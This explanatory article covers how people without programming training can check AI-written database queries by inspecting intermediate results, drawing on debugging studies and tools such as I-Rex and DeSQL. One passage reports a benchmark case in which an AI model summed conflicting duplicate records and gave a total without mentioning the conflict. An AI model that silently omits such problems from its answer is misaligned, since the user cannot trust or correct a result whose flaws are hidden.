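# How non-experts check AI-written queries and code by inspecting partial outputs

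## What does checking a program by its partial outputs involve?

Checking a program by its partial outputs means running part of it, looking at the result, and judging whether that part did what it should. Programmers routinely do this with their own code. In principle, people who can't read code can do it too, which matters in practice now that AI systems write database queries, data analyses and whole applications for people with no training in them. For example, a bookkeeper who asks a chatbot for last month's sales gets back a number and perhaps a block of code. She can't understand the code, but she can look through the list of orders behind the number for anything odd.

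A partial output is any output short of the full final result, such as a result on ten rows of data instead of a million, or the behaviour of an application with half its screens missing. One kind is an intermediate result, which is the result of a single step inside a query or program. The method is easiest to see in database queries, since they are short and most of their steps produce a table that a person can look at.

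### Tables, queries and joins

A relational database keeps its data in tables. Each table typically covers one kind of thing, such as students, cars or purchases, and each row describes one of those things, as O'Reilly's *Joining Tables in a Relational Database* explains. People ask questions of the database by writing queries in a language called SQL.

*Table Expressions*, a chapter in the manual for the open-source database system PostgreSQL, describes a query as a pipeline. The first stage builds a table from the stored ones. The next removes the rows that fail some condition, and another may group the remaining rows so that the query can calculate one total per group. Each stage works on the table the previous stage produced, and the person who ran the query sees only the final table.

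A query can also contain another query, a subquery, whose result stands in for a stored table. Someone can often copy a subquery out and run it alone. (Often, because some subqueries refer to columns of the query around them and won't run without it.)

The most important operation for what follows is the join, which combines rows of two tables that match on some column. An ordinary join returns one row for each matching pair, so a row in the first table with two matches appears twice in the result, and a row with no match disappears. Learners find joins hard. In *SQLRepair* (2021), an analysis of students' mistakes, 42 students made 350 attempts at an exercise that needed a join, and only one student solved it.

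### Errors that stop a query and errors that don't

A syntax error breaks the rules of SQL, so the database can't run the query and returns an error message. A query with a semantic error runs without an error message but does something other than what the person meant.

Brass and Goldberg (2005), in *Semantic Errors in SQL Queries*, give the example of a query for employees whose job is both "clerk" and "manager". Each employee in the table has one job, so the result is always empty, yet the two commercial databases they name ran the query without a warning. Ten of the 70 students who sat one exam exercise wrote a contradiction of this sort. A reader can see that such a query is wrong without knowing the task. With "or" in place of "and", the query lists all clerks and all managers, which is wrong only if the person wanted something else. Taipalus, Siponen and Vartiainen (2018), in *Errors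 and Complications in SQL Query Formulation*, use "semantic error" only for the first kind of mistake and call the second a logical error. Both are semantic errors in the wider sense above, but the second is harder for an automatic checker to find because the checker would need to know the intended meaning.

Silent errors of both kinds are common among students. In the exam answers that Brass and Goldberg marked, 24% contained a syntax error, 18% a semantic error visible without the task, 11% both, and 10% an error visible only to someone who knew the task. Grange (2024), in *Learning SQL from within*, cites a larger analysis of student attempts: 54% had syntax errors, another 40% ran but returned wrong results for at least one possible state of the data, and 6% were correct. So roughly 87% of the attempts that ran were wrong. These figures cover attempts rather than final answers, and students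 try again, but they don't fix every error. *What to Expect and What to Focus on in SQL Query Teaching* reports that, among 744 students, logical errors were more likely to stay uncorrected than syntax errors or semantic errors in the narrow sense. One likely reason is that a student with a syntax error knows there is something to fix.

Models make silent errors too. *NL2SQL-BUGs* (2025), a benchmark of semantic errors in text-to-SQL (where a model translates ordinary questions into SQL), includes queries that fail to remove duplicates and so return the same record more than once. *Both Ends Count! Just How Good are LLM Agents at "Text-to-Big SQL"?* (2026) sorted 930 incorrect queries by AI agents into types. Many would do a user little harm, since 627 of the errors were extra columns beside the right data. Other errors were worse. Among those where the query summarised rows in the wrong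 way, 44% confused the largest value with the number of rows. Both are numbers, so a person who sees only the result may have no reason to doubt it.

### A shop with four orders

Take a shop with four orders: A for 100, B for 50, C for 30 and D for 20. The owner asks an AI "What were total sales?" and the AI writes this query:

```
SELECT SUM(amount)
FROM orders
JOIN shipments ON shipments.order_id = orders.order_id;
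```

The answer comes out as 300. The order amounts add up to 200.

The shipments table has one row per parcel, and the shop sent order A in two parcels. With `SELECT *` in place of the first line, the database returns the joined table instead of the sum:

| Order | Amount | Parcel |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 1 |
| A | 100 | 2 |
| B | 50 | 3 |
| C | 30 | 4 |
| D | 20 | 5 |

There were four orders, but the table has five rows. Order A appears twice, so the sum counted its 100 twice. To see this, the owner needs to know how many orders there were, but not what a join is.

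This is a standard mistake. Google Cloud's *Understanding symmetric aggregates*, a help page for the analytics tool Looker, gives an example with three orders whose true total is 124.84. After the orders are joined to a table with one row for each item in an order, the sum is 223.44. The page says the error is easy to avoid with two tiny tables but much harder with many large ones, where someone could make it without realising. An older article from Looker calls the effect a "fanout" and says that people who learn joins and sums don't always learn how the two interact.

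An intermediate result is right or wrong only for a particular question, so looking at it without a question in mind achieves little. The five-row table would be right if the owner had asked how many parcels went out.

### The loop

What the owner did has four steps, and each asks something different of her.

1. Run a part. Somebody has to cut the query at a point where the piece still runs. A non-expert usually can't do this unaided, though a tool or the AI can do it for her, and there are several ways to make the cuts.
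2. Form an expectation of what the part should return. Here it is one row per order, so four rows. This takes knowledge of the shop and some idea of what the part is for.
3. Compare. Five rows against four is easy. So is 5,012 against 5,000 if the tool prints a row count, and it is hopeless if she has to scroll.
4. Move on or narrow down. If the output fits, go to the next part. If it doesn't, the error is in this part or in something that feeds it, so repeat the loop on a smaller piece. The orders table alone has four rows and the joined table has five, which leaves the join.

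It is probably better to do the second step before looking at the output of the first, because someone who has already seen five rows can easily find a reason why there should be five.

People who write SQL already check their queries by looking at partial outputs. Gathani, Lim and Battle (2020), in *Debugging Database Queries*, interviewed 20 database users: ten computing or business students and ten professionals with 3 to 25 years in industry. All 20 broke complex queries into simpler components, started with the simplest, and moved on once it returned what they expected. When a query ran but behaved oddly, they looked for an empty result, missing values, duplicates or an unexpected number of rows. An untrained person could look for these signs too, though the interviewees said none of their tools reported them by default. Some also tried their queries on a small made-up dataset, where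 they could work out the right answer by hand.

The second step can't be left out, but it's where the checker has least to go on. Software testers use the term test oracle for whatever a checker uses to decide whether an output is right: a known answer, a rule, or a person's judgement. Students often get a very good oracle. In the course that Taipalus and colleagues studied, the correct result table was displayed next to each exercise. They note the objection that this is unnatural, since nobody at work has the correct table while writing the query. The shop owner doesn't know the total either, which is why she asked for it. She has only a partial expectation, such as the number of orders, or that A cost 100 and should appear once.

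A wrong result can still meet a partial expectation. Suppose the shop hasn't shipped D yet. The join now drops D and still repeats A, so the table has the four rows the owner expected, and the total is 280. Because the row count matches, she may stop checking or look for the error in the wrong place. Checking which orders are in the table would have caught it. Grange makes a related point about software that grades students by comparing result tables, which is that a query can return the right table on one set of data and still be wrong on another. Counting rows also can't settle some questions, such as whether "total sales" should include orders that the shop later refunded.

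### Noticing, locating and repairing

Studies of debugging often report a single success rate for three different tasks. Noticing is realising that something is wrong, for example because 300 is more than the shop has taken all month. Locating is finding the part responsible, which here is the join. Repairing is changing the query so that it does what the owner meant, for instance by summing the orders table without a join.

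A University of Washington debugging guide for programming students divides the work into similar steps: finding the defective part of the code, finding out why it is defective, and changing it. These steps begin after a test has failed or a user has reported a bug, so the problem is already known. For a person with an AI's answer of 300 and no failed test, noticing that something is wrong may well be the hardest part.

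Inspecting intermediate results helps mainly with the first two tasks. Gathani and colleagues reviewed tools that record and display what happens at each stage of a query, and concluded that the user still has to interpret the display, identify the error and devise a solution. Success at one task doesn't guarantee success at the next. Brass and Goldberg describe students who noticed many duplicates in their results and added DISTINCT, the SQL keyword that removes repeated rows. This removed the duplicates but didn't fix the underlying fault, which was a table they had listed but never used.

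The shop owner might be tempted by the same patch, which sums only the distinct amounts. The query would then add 100, 50, 30 and 20 and return 200, which is correct only because no two orders happen to have the same amount. In Google Cloud's example, two of the three orders are for 50.36, so the patch would return 74.48 instead of 124.84. The owner could therefore notice the error, trace it to the join, accept a bad repair, see the right total, and still get a wrong total next month if two orders have the same amount.

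Debugging studies differ in which of these they measure. A study that asks people whether an answer is right measures noticing. One that tells them the query is broken and counts how many fix it doesn't measure noticing, and it combines the other two into a single result.

### The non-expert and the AI's code

A non-expert here is someone who cannot reliably write or read the query or program they are checking, however well they know its subject. The shop owner is a non-expert even though she knows her four orders thoroughly. *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors* (Ning, Tian and colleagues, 2023) uses the term similarly, for people with little programming experience. The definition here also depends on the code, so a statistician who reads her own scripts easily may be a non-expert when checking a web application. Most people in the studies above were students still learning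 SQL, and the course that Taipalus and colleagues studied included some with no previous experience of it. The evidence that people follow the loop comes instead from Gathani and colleagues' interviews with 20 database users. All of them had written queries for a course or at work, so their habits suggest that the loop comes naturally to people with some training, but don't show how well anyone else can do it.

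Checking AI-written code differs from checking one's own code in a few ways. Gathani and colleagues' interviewees talked about queries they had written themselves. Someone who writes a join has a reason for it and can use that reason to predict the result. The shop owner never asked for a join to shipments and may not know that her query contains one, so she has to work out what to expect from her knowledge of the business alone. She probably also faces a different mix of errors. An AI system that can run its own query can respond to an error message by rewriting the query before she sees anything, so the errors that reach her are mostly ones that produce no message. Repair is much faster, because she can type "you counted order A twice" and get a new query in seconds, though she then has to check that one as well.

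A recent case is similar to the shop example. *TrustDABench* (2026), a test of AI data analysis, took a manufacturer's ledger of 40 range-hood records and added a conflicting copy of one, with the same model and barcode range but a launch quantity of 25 instead of 43. Asked for the total number launched, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 summed all 41 rows and answered 1,176 without mentioning the conflict. The true total is 1,151 or 1,133, depending on which of the two records is valid. A person who knew to expect 40 records, or who looked for repeated barcodes, could have noticed and located the problem without reading any code. To fix it, someone has to find out how many units of that model the company launched.

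## How do people with little training debug queries and programs?

Most people who debug database queries seem to have taught themselves. Of the 20 database users that Gathani and colleagues interviewed, 19 relied on informal, manual techniques that they had developed or picked up on their own. Either 16 or 17 (the paper gives both figures) had never heard of a debugger for SQL, a tool that pauses a running program and displays its current values. Only one or two had ever used one.

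Most participants debugged by trial and error, changing the query, running it again and reading through the rows that came back. One graduate student admitted to having no systematic method. Participants often exported the results to Excel and filtered them to look for duplicates and other warning signs, but one said this stops working once the queries get bigger.

Participants were more orderly with complex queries, starting with the simplest component and working outwards. They included undergraduates whose queries were under 15 lines and analysts whose queries could reach 3,000 lines, so the habit probably doesn't come from any one course or employer, though four of the ten professionals said they had learned how to evaluate queries partly from colleagues and bosses. When interviewers asked about visual aids, participants often suggested a display of the intermediate results of chosen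 parts of a query, which they were already producing by hand.

All of them had some training, though, and an interview records only what people say they do.

### Debugging with an AI assistant

Sullivan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *How Do People Debug Complex SQL Queries With LLMs?*, watched 16 people debug queries that somebody else had written. Eight were beginners with less than a year of SQL experience, four had one to six years, and four had more than six. Even the beginners had some training, since all eight were university students and the researchers recruited participants through their own professional networks and a mailing list for database practitioners.

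Each participant had one 90-minute session to work on up to four broken queries, with a limit of 20 minutes per query. Participants could use ChatGPT and a search engine for three of the queries, and only the search engine for the fourth. Every query ran without an error message but returned the wrong rows. Participants had a description of what the query should do and a live database to run it on. They knew from the start that something was wrong, so the study doesn't measure whether they would have noticed.

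One of the four queries calculates bonus points. In a month when a customer uses at least 700 units, the amount above 700 adds to the customer's points. Any month below 700 wipes out the points so far. The query should return the first month in which a customer has more than 1,000 points, but it never wipes anything out. Take a customer who uses 1,300 units in January, 500 in February and 1,200 in March:

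| Month | Units | Points in the broken query | Correct points |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 1,300 | 600 | 600 |
| February | 500 | 600 | 0 |
| March | 1,200 | 1,100 | 500 |

The final output lists March as this customer's milestone month, and nothing about that row looks odd. The running totals are an intermediate result, stored in a temporary table that isn't displayed. Anyone who displayed that table and knew the rule could see that the 600 beside February should be 0.

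The researchers sorted participants' activity into three states. Orienting was working out what the query should do and what it actually did. Fixing covered both diagnosis and repair, because participants rarely said aloud which they were doing. Verifying was checking a possible repair. Participants spent most of their time orienting, with a median of 5.5 minutes, compared with 1.3 minutes each for fixing and verifying. In five of the 59 attempts, participants never got beyond orienting, and in another 12 they reached fixing but not verifying. In three of those 12, the participant submitted a repair without checking it.

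While orienting, 12 of the 16 participants ran the broken query, and nine altered it to look at intermediate results or to isolate one fragment. While verifying a repair, only five made such alterations, but 13 checked the final output. The reason fewer participants inspected intermediate results or fragments while verifying is unclear. Time pressure may explain some of it, and by then participants probably also had a theory of the error and only wanted to see the error disappear.

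The paper doesn't give the experience levels of the nine, but at least one must have been a beginner, because only eight participants weren't beginners. One beginner, an undergraduate, made up a small dataset and ran the broken query on it, which made the error easier to see. Another beginner and one advanced user said they would have built small test databases if they'd had more time.

Participants more often worked in their heads. Thirteen invented concrete cases, like the customer above, and traced what the query would do with each. Twelve matched phrases in the description to pieces of the SQL. Some went through the clauses and subqueries one at a time and ruled out those that looked consistent with the task. This is the component-by-component method from Gathani and colleagues' interviews, done partly by reading. A non-expert can invent the customer but can't trace the SQL, so she has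 to run the query on that customer or have someone run it for her.

### With the assistant, without it, and the assistant alone

Participants completed 32 of 43 attempts with the assistant and 5 of 16 without it. Sullivan and colleagues treat this large difference as exploratory because of the study's design. Unassisted tasks took much longer in pilot sessions, so the researchers gave each person three assisted tasks and only one unassisted task, which left just 16 unassisted attempts. They rotated the tasks so that each query served equally often as the unassisted one. But the 20-minute limit may have affected how people used the assistant, and the last three participants had a newer model than the other 13.

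Only 24 of the 37 completed tasks were correct (23 of 32 with the assistant and 1 of 5 without). The researchers don't compare these two figures, and one more success without the assistant would have doubled that group's rate. The total is more informative, because in 13 cases someone finished with a query that was still wrong, even though they knew the original was broken and could run anything they liked.

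The researchers also gave the same four tasks to the models alone. Each model received the description and the broken query ten times per task. A response counted as correct if its query returned the same rows as a reference query.

| Task | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers who only visit stations that stock their preferred product | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Customers who have bought every product at every station they visit | 100% | 100% | 100% |
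| Customers whose consumption grew for three months running | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| First month above 1,000 bonus points | 90% | 0% | 10% |

Thirteen of the 16 participants were using GPT-5.4, which could repair these queries almost every time. Yet only 23 of the 43 assisted attempts ended in a correct query. GPT-5.5's 0% may be partly due to a different interpretation of the task. It seems to have restarted the points after a gap in a customer's monthly records, which the reference query didn't do. The models were much better at repairing queries than at writing them. When they wrote the last two queries from the description and the database layout, they were right at most 10% of the time.

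Much of the gap between the model alone and the people using it probably comes from what participants asked for. Of their 136 prompts, 41% asked only for help understanding something, and 26% asked the model to diagnose or repair the query. Sixty prompts contained or referred to SQL, and in 33 of those the model had neither a description of the task nor information about the database. Without these, a model can explain the SQL but can't determine whether the query does what someone wanted. Undergraduates never supplied a task description. Some participants held back on purpose, such as one who sent a fragment and asked for "just a small hint". Several students said they learned less if they saw the answer too early. A shop owner who wants her sales total doesn't have that reason to hold back, so she may not show the same restraint.

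In eight attempts, the assistant proposed a repair before the participant had tried one. The participant then had to verify the repair before adopting or changing it. This is close to the position of a non-expert with an AI-written query, who sees a finished answer and only has to check it. The participants could read the SQL, but they still weren't always comfortable checking it. One beginner said that if ChatGPT only gives a solution and calls it correct, "I cannot verify it", and used ChatGPT as a thinking partner instead.

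### Spreadsheets, where the intermediate results are already on display

Studies of spreadsheet users are a closer match for people without training. Spreadsheets also remove one obstacle to debugging, because each formula cell displays its own result and users don't have to extract a subquery to see what a step returned.

Prabhakararao, Cook and colleagues (2003), in *Strategies and Behaviors of End-User Programmers with Interactive Fault Localization*, observed ten business students with spreadsheet experience. Each student debugged two spreadsheets in a research system, one for course grades and one for payroll. The researchers had planted five faults in each. Students had 15 minutes for the grades and 30 for the payroll. They received a description of each spreadsheet and one or two examples of correct outputs for given inputs, so they could check some of their results against known answers.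 Together, they located 69 of the 100 faults (ten per student) and corrected 60.

The students sometimes opened formulas in no particular order, and sometimes started from a cell with a wrong value and traced it back through the cells that fed it. For instance, someone who sees that net pay is wrong can check gross pay and tax, and if the tax is wrong, check the cells that the tax formula uses. Tracing is component-by-component checking in reverse, and it can only start once somebody has noticed a wrong value.

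The students located 35 of the 40 simple faults (typing mistakes and wrong cell references), and their search method usually made little difference. The method also mattered little when the faulty formula was in the same cell as the wrong value. But when the fault was in a different cell, only tracing worked, and the students located 16 faults that way. This is probably the most useful result here for anyone checking an AI's query, since a wrong total often comes from a join or a filter several steps earlier.

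Tracing didn't come easily, though. The students rarely did it by reading formulas and remembering which cell refers to which. They mostly relied on arrows that the system could draw between cells, or on shading, which was available to only five of the ten. These five could mark a value as right or wrong, and the system then coloured the cells most likely to be at fault. They traced nearly twice as often as the other five. But one of them forgot the feature existed, and another gave up after a single mark because it coloured only the cell he had just marked.

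In *End-User Debugging Strategies*, Grigoreanu, Burnett and colleagues (2012) used a larger spreadsheet in ordinary Excel. Their eight participants were university students with some experience of spreadsheet formulas. Four had no programming experience, and the other four had taken some kind of introductory class. The spreadsheet was a real grade book with 1,718 cells, 288 of them formulas. It contained ten errors that spreadsheet users had made in an earlier study. Participants had 45 minutes and a handout explaining how the grade book should work.

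| Field of study | Programming class | Errors found | Correct repairs | Failed repairs | Rechecks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business administration | Yes | 9 | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| Mechanical engineering | Yes | 8 | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| Pharmacy | Yes | 6 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Rangeland ecology | No | 5 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Animal science | Yes | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Mechanical engineering | No | 4 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Animal science | No | 3 | 1 | 7 | 2 |
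| Biochemistry | No | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 |

Together, the participants found 41 of a possible 80 errors and correctly repaired 26. They raised only three false alarms, but about half of their 51 attempted repairs failed. They rechecked a repair 33 times. The researchers connect this with earlier work on spreadsheets, which suggested that users take the appearance of a recalculated value as enough proof that a repair worked.

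The four participants who had taken a programming class found 28 errors, and the four who hadn't taken one found 13. That is a large difference given that the classes were mostly single introductory courses, but with eight people it could easily be chance, and the study wasn't designed to test it.

How an error looked on the screen also mattered. Six of the ten errors were formulas that differed from those in neighbouring cells, such as a class average that left out some students. Excel can flag many of these automatically, and a person can spot them without knowing what the formula is for. Three others were repeated across a whole row or column, such as a "greater than" that should have been "greater than or equal to". No cell looked out of place, so participants could catch these errors only by comparing the cells with the handout. Participants often found one of these errors but repaired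 it less often than any other, because the repair needed a new and more complicated formula.

### Looking in a sensible order

Grigoreanu and colleagues analysed four of the eight sessions in detail, those of the most and least successful woman and the most and least successful man. All four participants spent between half and two-thirds of their time gathering information, much as the SQL users spent most of theirs orienting themselves. They could all see the same values, but differed mainly in the order in which they looked and whether they followed anything up.

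The most successful woman went through the grade book area by area, learned how its parts fitted together, and then made most of her repairs in a batch. None of them failed. The most successful man worked on each error as he found it until he had fixed it. One error took him from minute 8 to minute 32. Both methods had drawbacks. She forgot to go back to some errors she had found, and she spent more than ten minutes following Excel's 202 warning triangles, which led her to one more error. He fixed only two errors in the first half of the session, while she fixed six.

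The two least successful participants kept interrupting themselves. The woman said she would focus on letter grades and ignore total points, then spent six minutes on total points and seven on grade averages. Nothing she did after minute 12 led to a successful repair. The man often jumped from one cell to the next in under a second, too quickly to read a formula.

He also tried Excel's Evaluate Formula command, which works through a formula step by step and displays each intermediate result. He stepped through a long formula for one student's grade, saw that the outcome was an F, and said it didn't make any sense. He seems to have had every intermediate result he needed but no clear idea what any of them should have been. The researchers had shown him the command in a tutorial shortly before, and most participants had never used it or Excel's other auditing features until that day. The study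 therefore shows what people do with such tools after being shown them, but not whether they would have found them on their own.

Confidence may affect whether people try a debugging tool at all. In earlier spreadsheet studies by Beckwith and others, which Grigoreanu and colleagues review, women were less confident than men about debugging and less willing to try new debugging features, which in some cases led to worse results. Men's willingness to try the features was unrelated to their confidence. The same review covers *Testing vs. code inspection vs. what else?* (2008), in which spreadsheet users debugged and then described their strategies. Success was associated with reading formulas broadly among women and with following the flow of data from cell to cell among men. Two of the four detailed sessions fit that pattern, but the other two don't fit any pattern very well.

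### Print statements

An ordinary program doesn't display its intermediate values by default, so programmers add print statements, lines that write a value to the screen as the program runs. They also comment out code, marking some lines so that the computer skips them, to see what the rest does. Both methods produce partial outputs, much like running a subquery alone.

In *Debugging: The Good, the Bad, and the Quirky* (2008), beginning programmers first wrote a solution to a typical introductory problem, then debugged a version that ran but contained logic errors. Many found and fixed the errors by tracing the code, commenting out parts of it, adding print statements and testing methodically. Some spotted code that "just didn't look right". Others used few strategies or applied them badly, and occasionally added new errors.

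The conditions suited them because they had just solved the problem themselves, so they knew what the program should do and roughly what its values should be. They could also write the line that displays a value. A non-expert can't write that line and wouldn't know which value to display or where. She may be able to ask an AI to add the print statements, but she still has to choose which values to display or let the AI choose them.

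### How much of this comes naturally?

People without any training will run something, watch what happens and try again. Grigoreanu and colleagues describe a 1986 experiment by Shrager and Klahr in which non-technical participants received a programmable toy and no manual. Participants first tried to control it directly. When that failed, they formed guesses from what they had seen, tested them on the toy and revised them. Database users described the same trial and error to Gathani and colleagues. Reading the values in a spreadsheet needs no more training than this.

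Producing a partial output that isn't already on the screen looks much more like a learned skill. Seven of Sullivan and colleagues' 16 participants never altered a broken query to see its partial outputs while they were orienting, although they all knew some SQL and the queries were hard. People rarely traced a wrong value back to its source without arrows or colours to follow. The database users who did check component by component had years of practice or had taken a course, and some had a boss who showed them how.

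Choosing what to look at next also seems to take some learning. Jeffries found in 1982 that novices do better if they read a program in the order in which it runs than from top to bottom like a text. Other researchers asked spreadsheet users what they wanted to know while debugging, and the users mentioned strategies as well as features. In *Explaining Debugging Strategies to End-User Programmers*, Subrahmaniyan, Kissinger and colleagues noted that there had been little research on how programming environments could explain debugging strategy, and tried out video and text explanations.

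Training can also teach people to wait for an error message. For *Novice Perceptions on Effective Elements of PostgreSQL Error Messages*, Taipalus, Grahn and colleagues (2025) had 165 students at the end of a database course repair 16 queries, each with a syntax error, and describe what made each message useful. The students most often mentioned that the message showed the position of the error (40% of mentions), followed by a clear statement of what was wrong (26%). In other words, they valued having errors detected and located for them. The researchers describe novices as treating the compiler, the software that checks the query, as an "unerring authority" on whether a query is wrong. If so, novices may assume that a query is correct because it runs without an error message. That assumption would be wrong for a query with a semantic error, but the study covered only syntax errors, so it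 can't confirm that novices make it.

None of these people were strictly non-experts. The spreadsheet users come closest, and even they could read a formula. My best guess is that someone who can't read the code at all will look at intermediate results that are already on display, but is unlikely to produce them herself or know which to look at first. The evidence points fairly clearly in that direction, but the guess would be hard to defend from this evidence alone.

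## How can a query or program be divided into steps that a person can inspect?

If non-experts rarely produce intermediate results themselves, a tool has to produce them. Its designers have to decide where each step ends, which is surprisingly hard in SQL.

### Why a query has no obvious place to pause

An ordinary program is a series of instructions that the computer carries out in order, so a debugger can pause after any line. An SQL query describes the rows someone wants, and the database decides the order of work. The stages in PostgreSQL's manual (join, filter, group) define what the answer must be, but the database's optimizer looks for a faster way to get the same answer. *DeSQL* (Haroon, Brown and Gulzar, 2024) gives the example of a query that joins customers to their demographic records and keeps the customers born after 1980. Spark, a system for processing data on many computers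 at once, removes the older customers before the join, so it never produces the full joined table that the query seems to describe.

Showing people the steps the database actually ran would often confuse them. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *I-Rex*, point out that the optimizer's plan may look nothing like the written query, and adding one simple condition can change the plan greatly. Even under the same plan, rows can come out in a different order on each run, depending on memory and the timing of parallel work. Someone who edits a query and runs it again would struggle to tell which differences came from the edit.

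The alternative is to divide the query as it is written and run each subquery alone. This fails for correlated subqueries, which refer to the query around them, as in "the suppliers of this part", because they have a separate result for each row of the outer query.

### Marking a fragment

*Observing SQL Queries in their Natural Habitat* (Grust and Rittinger, 2013) describes a debugger called Habitat. The user highlights any piece of a query, from one comparison to a whole subquery, and Habitat generates a new query that returns the values of that piece.

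In one example, a query lists parts and uses a correlated subquery to look up each part's cost. The query stops with an error if the subquery returns more than one cost for a part. The user can't run the subquery alone because it refers to the current part in the outer query. She could delete that reference and count the costs for each part, but she'd then be running a different query and would have to work out whether it was a fair substitute.

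Habitat treats the highlighted piece as a function, where a part number goes in and costs come out. It displays both side by side:

| Part number | Costs returned by the subquery |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20.00 |
| 2 | 10.00 |
| 3 | 30.00 and 10.00 |
| 4 | none |

Part 3 has two suppliers, so it has two costs.

Habitat's output is harder to interpret in another of Grust and Rittinger's examples, where a query returns the wrong result without an error message. The query should list parts whose stock is no larger than the number of orders for them. A faster version omits a part with no stock and no orders, because it joins the stock table to a table of order counts, which has no row for a part that nobody ordered. When the user highlights the comparison between stock and orders, Habitat displays 12 rows and marks six of them as true, although the query returns only one part. Habitat has compared each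 of four stock rows with each of three order counts, even when they belong to different parts. SQL defines a join this way, but anyone who doesn't know that would probably find the display baffling.

The user also has to choose what to highlight, so she needs to read the query well enough to suspect a part of it. A later version, described in *A SQL Debugger Built from Spare Parts* (Dietrich and Grust, 2015), can debug recursive queries, which build on their own results, but the user still has to highlight the parts.

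### Tracing a query block by block

I-Rex automatically divides a query into blocks, one for the main query and one for each subquery. It divides a typical block into stages: join and filter, grouping, and final output. The order always follows the written query, even if the optimizer would choose a different one. A correlated subquery works like a function that the outer query calls repeatedly, and the user can open it for one particular row.

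Hu and colleagues demonstrate this on a small database of bars. It records the price of each beer at each bar, how often each drinker visits each bar in a week, and which beers each drinker likes. On every visit, a drinker buys one bottle of each beer that they like or that costs $2 or less. The query should return each bar's weekly revenue. Without the final sorting, the faulty query amounts to this:

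```
SELECT s.bar, SUM(s.price * f.times)
FROM Serves s, Frequents f
WHERE s.bar = f.bar
  AND (s.price <= 2
       OR EXISTS (SELECT * FROM Likes l
                  WHERE l.drinker = f.drinker))
GROUP BY s.bar;
```

The result for a bar called Edge is $38.50, which looks too high to someone who knows the bar. She selects that row, and I-Rex highlights the rows behind it at every earlier stage. Four rows from the join-and-filter stage feed into the total:

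| Beer | Price | Drinker | Visits | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amstel | $4.00 | Ben | 4 | $16.00 |
| Amstel | $4.00 | Dan | 3 | $12.00 |
| Corona | $1.50 | Ben | 4 | $6.00 |
| Corona | $1.50 | Dan | 3 | $4.50 |

She picks the first row, and I-Rex shows each condition and whether it is true for that row. The price condition is false, since Amstel costs more than $2, but the EXISTS condition is true, which should mean that Ben likes Amstel. She then opens the subquery for this row. It returns two beers that Ben likes, Budweiser and Dixie, but not Amstel. The subquery only checks whether Ben likes any beer. Adding a condition that the beer he likes is the beer on sale fixes the query, which removes Ben's $16 and leaves $22.50.

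The owner of Edge could probably do the first half of this without reading SQL, because she may know that Ben never orders Amstel. The truth values and the subquery would be harder for her. But telling an AI that Ben doesn't buy Amstel might be enough for it to repair the query.

Hu and colleagues tested I-Rex in 2022 on students who had just become familiar with SQL. Each student was given two faulty queries to debug, along with the wrong and correct outputs for each, so the study didn't test whether students would notice an error. Students could use I-Rex only on the second query, and using it was optional. Of 237 students, 140 gave usable answers for both queries, and 75 of those used I-Rex.

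| Problem | Mean time with I-Rex | Mean time without | Errors found with I-Rex | Errors found without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.9 min | 20.6 min | 1.13 of 2 | 1.18 of 2 |
| 2 | 19.1 min | 27.6 min | 1.91 of 3 | 1.85 of 3 |

Students who used I-Rex were about eight minutes faster but didn't find more errors. I'd be cautious about the time difference because everyone who used I-Rex had chosen it and was on their second problem, while most of the answers without it came from students on their first problem. Practice could explain part of the difference. Some students found the display intimidating at first.

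### Splitting a query automatically

Running subqueries one at a time is slow when the data are spread over many computers. DeSQL automatically splits a query into subqueries and captures the intermediate data while Spark runs the whole query once.

DeSQL divides a query into steps using the grammar of SQL, which defines some parts of a query as optional. A filter is optional, for example, so DeSQL produces one subquery without the filter and another with it. Each new subquery adds at most one operation to an earlier one. DeSQL also labels every operation in the original query and keeps the labels attached while the optimizer rearranges the operations. As rows come out of an operation on the cluster, DeSQL copies them and tags the copies with that operation's label, so the user can later ask for the data from any step.

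Some steps have no data because the optimizer removed them or merged them with others. A filter for visits where "the patron is Ben, or the patron came more than once" may run as a single test, so no table of Ben's visits alone exists. DeSQL then computes the missing table from the nearest step whose data it captured.

Haroon and colleagues illustrate DeSQL with a query for bars whose beers appeal to more than three patrons. The answer wrongly includes a bar called The Edge. Three people like Amstel, the same three like Corona, and The Edge serves both, so the joined table has six rows for three people. This is the same mistake as counting order A twice in the shop example. DeSQL displays the joined table, where the repeated names are visible. But at the step that adds grouping, it displays only one row per bar, each with Ben's name in it, so the double counting is no longer visible.

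In tests on ten queries, DeSQL added an average of 10% to the running time. Haroon and colleagues also asked 15 participants to find the cause of a wrong output in two debugging tasks. Those using DeSQL took 74% less time than those debugging by hand. DeSQL is made for developers, who switch it on by adding code to a Spark program. It doesn't support correlated subqueries, so it couldn't trace the bar revenue query.

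### How large should a step be?

Larger steps leave fewer tables to inspect, but they can hide why a row disappeared. A row missing after I-Rex's join-and-filter stage may have had no match or may have failed a condition. The user has to select the relevant input rows and look at the truth values to find out which.

Two errors in the same step can also cancel out, as when the shop's join dropped order D and repeated order A. A tool that showed unmatched orders separately from matched ones would have exposed both errors.

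Smaller steps avoid this but produce more tables. DeSQL splits one of its test queries, which uses four tables, into 12 subqueries. A person who opens only three of them may well miss the one that matters, since a single step, such as grouping, can change a lot. An expert can skip the steps she trusts, but tools for people who can't read SQL, such as DIY, STEPS and SQLucid, have to do more to choose which steps the user inspects.

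### Which rows should the person see?

An intermediate result can be far larger than the final one. Printing the joined table from a standard test query on a one-gigabyte database took Hu and colleagues more than an hour. I-Rex therefore loads one page at a time, with 50 rows per page in most of their tests. But I-Rex doesn't suggest where to look, so someone who reads the first page of a large table sees whichever rows sort first.

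A random sample is fairer but can miss rare errors. Suppose one order in 1,000 goes out in two parcels. A random sample of 50 orders, with all their parcels, has only about a 5% chance of including one of those orders. Sampling the two tables separately is much worse. If a tool takes a random 1% of orders and a random 1% of parcels, an order with two parcels appears twice in the join only if all three of its rows are sampled, a one-in-a-million chance. Most of the sampled orders would also have no parcel in the sample, so they would drop out of the join and the query would appear to lose orders. It's probably better for a tool to search the full data for repeated or unmatched rows and then display a few of them.

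Selecting a suspicious result, as the owner of Edge did, avoids sampling, but it works only for rows that are in the result. To find out why a bar is missing, the user has to start from its row in an input table and follow it forward until it disappears.

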